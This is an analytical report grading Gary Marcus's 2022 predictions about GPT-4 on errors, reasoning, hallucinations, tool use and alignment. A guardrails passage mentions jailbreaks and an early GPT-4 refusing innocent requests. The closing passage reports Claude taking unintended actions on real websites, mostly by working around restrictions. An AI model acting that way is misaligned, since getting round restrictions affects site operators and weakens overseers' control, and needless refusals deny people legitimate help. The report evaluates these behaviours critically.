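Dave Goldblatt (2026) made the largest attempt to grade Marcus in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from 474 posts published on Marcus's blog since May 2022 and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best when he was specific and technical.

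Goldblatt gave some results by topic when he answered critics on the technology forum Hacker News, in a discussion reproduced on frontpage. The evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble. He also said that the evidence went most strongly against Marcus's claims that deep learning was hitting a wall, and that Marcus had made more of these claims even as the contradictions accumulated.

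Language models did all the scoring, and no human verified the verdicts. Goldblatt used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT separately and then combined the results. The ChatGPT version relied on documents from AI companies, which are not neutral judges of Marcus's criticisms. The figures in Goldblatt's essay came from Claude, which gave verdicts without recording its sources or reasons. When a critic asked why Claude had marked a claim about Tesla's marketing as supported, Goldblatt admitted that the dataset did not show the evidence. He called the dataset "closer to a structured first draft than a final verdict".

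Even if every claim were scored correctly, the result would depend on which claims were counted. One critic found that many of the supported claims were vague, obvious or matters of opinion, including the remark that a cat holding a remote control should not have a human hand. Each such claim counts as much as a risky forecast. Marcus also repeats himself, so a safe claim he makes in ten posts can count in his favor ten times. The figure for hallucinations covers nearly four years of statements, so it can't be used to grade his December 2022 predictions about GPT-4.

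## The seven predictions checked against the evidence

GPT-4 already existed when Marcus made his predictions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document about the model's risks, training ended in August 2022, and the company spent the following months testing the model and adjusting its behaviour. Marcus was predicting the flaws of a nearly finished product, and his information about it came from rumours and the impressions of people who had tried it.

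The grades below are this report's own and apply to GPT-4 and the versions of it that OpenAI released in 2023. Each prediction gets one grade on the lenient reading, under which any occurrence of the flaw is enough, and one on the strict reading. Where Marcus named no use that the flaw would block, the strict reading requires the flaw to be bad enough to justify words such as "common".

### Errors, hallucinations and guardrails

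OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides some of the best evidence for Marcus. It lists much the same limitations that earlier GPT models had. GPT-4 hallucinated, could accept obviously false statements from users, and sometimes made simple reasoning errors that seemed inconsistent with its abilities in other areas. OpenAI had no incentive to invent these faults, so its report is enough to count the predictions about errors and hallucinations as true on the lenient reading.

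The exam results in the same report show that GPT-4's performance was uneven. It scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam but in the bottom 5% on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. In American school mathematics contests, it scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12 but 30 on the AMC 10, which is meant for younger students. Anyone who had seen only the AMC 12 score would have expected a higher score on the AMC 10. This fits Marcus's claim that it would be hard to predict when the model would fail.

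OpenAI could predict GPT-4's average performance quite well. Before training finished, it used models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power to forecast GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems. But it also noted that performance on an individual problem can get worse as models grow, and users want to know how the model will do on their particular problem.

The model's own confidence might have helped. Before OpenAI fine-tuned it with human feedback, GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice benchmark, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. Fine-tuning made the calibration much worse, and the public used the fine-tuned model.

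On the strict reading, the prediction about stupid errors remains undecided. Human raters compared answers to 5,214 prompts and preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 70.2% of the time. That is good evidence that GPT-4 was better at doing what people wanted, but the comparison didn't measure how many of GPT-4's answers contained a stupid error.

The hallucination figures similarly don't show how often GPT-4 hallucinated. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model told to use only a given text, for example to summarize it, adds something that isn't there. These are large improvements, but they are differences between scores, not error rates. OpenAI also designed the factuality questions to elicit false answers, so even the raw scores would not show how often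 GPT-4 hallucinated in ordinary use.

The evidence supports Marcus's phrase "easily induced" better than "common". In one multiple-choice question, GPT-4 had to give the surname of an American guitarist called Elvis who was the son of an actor. It chose Presley, but the correct answer was Perkins. OpenAI also pointed out in the system card that hallucinations can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because people learn to trust it.

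Marcus expected GPT-4's guardrails to be both too weak and too strong. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, but jailbreaks still existed. On a standard test, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. An early version of GPT-4 was also too cautious and refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, so OpenAI adjusted the model to answer. The company acknowledged that its training methods could still make models refuse innocent requests. Marcus was right about both kinds of failure, though OpenAI had made progress on both.

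The prediction about alignment holds up on either reading. OpenAI described its safeguards as limited and "brittle in some cases", and found that GPT-4 continued to reinforce social biases. Marcus had predicted that people would discover examples of concealed bias within "days or months", and OpenAI published its own findings when it released the model. He had also predicted that GPT-4 would not reliably keep to shared values. OpenAI evidently agreed that training alone could not ensure that it would, since it also recommended monitoring for abuse. Whether the remaining problem was "critical" is a matter of judgement.

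### Reasoning about medicine, minds and the physical world

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, tested GPT-4 on official practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. On the larger of two sets, with 2,173 questions, GPT-4 got 86.65% right when the prompt included five sample questions with answers, and 83.76% without them. GPT-3.5 got 53.61% and 49.10%, respectively. The pass mark is about 60%. One question in seven referred to an image that GPT-4 couldn't see, but it still got about 70% of those questions right.

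This is an impressive result, but it is weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could give reliable medical advice. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a list of possible answers, whereas a patient may leave out an important symptom. The researchers also used a software setting that steered the model towards answering with one of the listed letters, so it had little chance to refuse or to invent a dangerous treatment, the two outcomes Marcus had described. Nori and colleagues urged caution and suggested lower-stakes uses with expert oversight. Marcus was probably right about medical advice, since the model got 13% of the questions wrong even under these conditions, but the study did not test his claim directly.

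His prediction about psychological reasoning looks weaker. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 five tests, each in 15 separate sessions, and compared it with 250 people. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining the behaviour of characters in strange stories. Both got almost everything right on false-belief tests, which ask where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were out of the room. The researchers wrote new items for the four tests that were already public, and GPT-4 did about as well on the new items, so contamination of its training data is an unlikely explanation for its scores.

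GPT-4 did worse than people only at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story did not say. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, it gave the right answer every time. It could apparently infer the answer but avoided giving one that the story did not state outright.

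Small changes to the false-belief stories, such as making a container transparent, caused GPT models to fail. Marcus could fairly cite this as the kind of brittleness he had in mind. But when Strachan and colleagues gave the altered stories to 757 people, the participants also failed on half of the alterations.

The strongest evidence for the second prediction comes from mathematics and physics. *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) describes tests of the model on 105 original problems in the summer of 2023. Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson were an unusual pair of examiners, because Davis is Marcus's frequent co-author and Aaronson, a computer scientist, was on leave at OpenAI. GPT-4 had two plug-ins, which are connections to other software. Wolfram Alpha is a mathematical engine with large databases of facts, and Code Interpreter lets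 the model write and run Python programs.

| Problems | With Wolfram Alpha | With Code Interpreter | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 elaborate calculations, by Davis | 8.25 | 10 | not applicable |
| 53 questions needing no calculation, by Davis | 30.7 | 34.2 | 22.6 |
| 20 calculations of more natural interest, by Aaronson | 14.3 | 13.8 | not applicable |

Some of the failures were on easy questions. In one, Joe says that he and Beth each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. This is possible because the lake is long, but GPT-4 answered no with both plug-ins. Eight multiple-choice questions were about what an astronomer on the moon would see during an eclipse, and GPT-4 got two right with Wolfram Alpha and three with Code Interpreter. It also solved problems that strong students would find hard.

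Davis and Aaronson called the raw scores "meaningless in themselves" because they had chosen the problems to suit their own interests, and the gap between Davis's calculations and Aaronson's shows how much that choice matters. They rated the overall performance as that of a middling undergraduate. But even with plug-ins, which Marcus's prediction did not allow for, GPT-4 remained "far from reliable". On the strict reading, his prediction was right about mathematical and physical reasoning, doubtful about psychological reasoning, and untested on medical advice.

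### Connecting GPT-4 to other software

Marcus predicted that developers could not just connect GPT-4 directly to a database or virtual assistant and get predictable results. OpenAI announced its first plug-ins, including one from the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, on 23 March 2023, nine days after releasing the model. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* explains that a plug-in's developer wrote a description of what it could do, the system added this description to the conversation, and the model decided when to use the plug-in.

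*Function calling and other API updates* (2023) describes function calling, which OpenAI added in June. A developer lists the functions a program can perform and the information each one needs, and the model turns a user's request into a call to one of them. For example, "Who are my top ten customers this month?" becomes a request to a customer database. Within six months of Marcus's post, OpenAI was selling a tool for both of the uses he had named. The company also advised developers to ask users for confirmation before the software sent an email or bought anything, which suggests it did not consider the results fully predictable.

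OpenAI later measured how unreliable the connection was. Its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 followed complex data formats less than 40% of the time in the company's tests. To compensate, developers had added other software and repeated failed requests. With extra training, a new version of GPT-4o reached 93%.

To reach 100%, OpenAI added a technique called constrained decoding. A model writes its output in small pieces, and before each one, the software blocks any piece the required format does not permit. If a booking program expects a number of guests, the model cannot put a word there. OpenAI also made the technique available for function calls made with the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

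A valid format does not guarantee correct content. A request to book a table for four on Friday is valid even if the customer asked for five on Saturday, and OpenAI warned that models could still fill in the wrong values. Davis and Aaronson saw a related failure in which GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha 40 times to find the date of the Hundred Years' War and then gave up, although it can give the date without any plug-in.

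Marcus was right that connecting GPT-4 to other software would not be simple or fully predictable. But developers still connected it to databases and booking services, so his prediction, read strictly, is only partly true.

### Diplomacy, driving and robots

OpenAI noted in its plug-in announcement that a language model by itself can only emit text. Part of the fifth prediction is therefore very safe, because a program that only emits text cannot drive a car "without external aids". The sensible way to check Marcus's three examples is to ask whether GPT-4 could have made the necessary decisions if other software had carried them out.

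The evidence on Diplomacy is indirect but favors Marcus's prediction. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, failed to finish a minimal single-player version of the game, though GPT-4o finished it. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) cites an analysis that traced Cicero's success mainly to better strategy rather than skill in communication, and another study in which GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play at strategy games. A model that writes persuasive messages but plans badly would probably lose to Cicero. None of these studies tested GPT-4 against Cicero directly.

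*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that can run on GPT-4 and that beat Cicero. The agent stores its past games, looks up similar situations, estimates whether other players are lying and sets itself intermediate goals. It gains experience by playing against copies of itself. Marcus had ruled out external aids, so this result does not refute his prediction, but it suggests that GPT-4 needed less specialised help than he might have expected.

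*On the Road with GPT-4V(ision)* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on photographs and frames from driving videos. The model understood scenes and other road users' intentions well, in some respects better than existing driving systems. But it misread a small, distant traffic light until the researchers enlarged the picture, and it had trouble with directions and spatial reasoning. The researchers called its mistakes with traffic lights unacceptable for a mature driving system. They picked their examples by hand and did not let the model control a car, but those mistakes are enough to make it an unreliable driver.

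There is no comparable test for the robot example, and "anything like as versatile" could not be a precise standard because Rosie is a cartoon character. Marcus was clearly right that GPT-4 was not an AGI, and he was probably right about all three examples.

### Whether tools and trained reasoning vindicate Marcus

The seventh prediction was that the field would turn from purely scaling language models to combining them with other techniques. GPT-4 alone cannot show whether this was correct, but the software OpenAI attached to the model helped start the dispute.

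Marcus has a good case that the turn has happened. Python and the grammar that OpenAI uses in constrained decoding are symbolic systems that follow exact rules, and engineers gave them jobs that the neural network did unreliably. Search engines supply facts that the network may not have. If larger models had made these tools unnecessary, OpenAI would have had little reason to add them.

The opposing case is that the language model still does most of the reasoning. It writes the Python program, determines when to run it and interprets the result, much as a person uses a calculator. Benjamin Todd similarly described reasoning models as language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. The follow-up to Davis and Aaronson's experiment supports him, because scores rose with a model trained to reason rather than with a better plug-in. In *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*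 (2024), OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview got 48 of the 53 calculation-free questions right. GPT-4 had got 28 completely right with Wolfram Alpha and 31 with Code Interpreter. On Aaronson's 20 problems, o1-preview got 18 right.

What happened to the two plug-ins is also awkward for Marcus's view. OpenAI ended support for plug-ins in April 2024. GPT-4 could still write and run Python, but it apparently lost its connection to Wolfram Alpha, whose databases and mathematical methods were closer to the built-in knowledge that Marcus wanted.

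Unlike Cicero, which had a separate strategic planner trained on human games, Richelieu uses the language model itself to plan. The surrounding software organises the model's work and stores its memories. Marcus could point to this added structure, but his opponents could reply that the strategy comes from the language model.

If Marcus meant only that developers would combine language models with other techniques, he was right, and well within his ten-year window. But his 2022 post called for "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core", and a language model that can run Python does not meet that description. The symbolic notes that GPT-6 Astra kept while playing games might come closer, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about the model to tell. His claim that trustworthy AGI will need such an architecture remains open.

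### The grades for GPT-4

| Prediction | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Main reason for the strict grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stupid errors, hard to control | True | Undecided | OpenAI admitted simple errors but gave no rate |
| 2. Unreliable reasoning | True | Partly true | Weak on new maths and physics problems, strong on most theory-of-mind tests, untested on medical advice |
| 3. Common hallucinations and unbalanced guardrails | True | Undecided | Large improvements over GPT-3.5, but no rate for everyday use |
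| 4. No simple, predictable connection to other software | True | Partly true | Complex formats often failed, but developers still built the connections |
| 5. Not an AGI | True | Probably true | No direct test against Cicero or with a robot |
| 6. Alignment unsolved | True | Largely true | Brittle safeguards, jailbreaks and bias |
| 7. A turn to more structured systems | Not gradable | Not gradable | Concerns the whole field, over decades |

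### The same flaws in late 2026

Mathematical reasoning has improved the most. In April 2023 Marcus wrote that "GPT's regurgitate ideas; they don't invent them", and he did not expect this to change, adding that their forte "always will be" making things up. This is hard to reconcile with the result he welcomed in November 2026, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, because a model cannot copy the first proof of an open conjecture from its training data. Marcus did say in 2023 that GPTs could not make discoveries "on their own", and Claude had help from Alpöge and a proof checker. But new mathematics produced with help is still not regurgitation, so his remark is wrong as a description of today's models.

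Hallucinations and poor control persist. In September 2026, Marcus still gave making things up as his first example of AI's weaknesses. Control matters more now that models act on websites as well as answer questions. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
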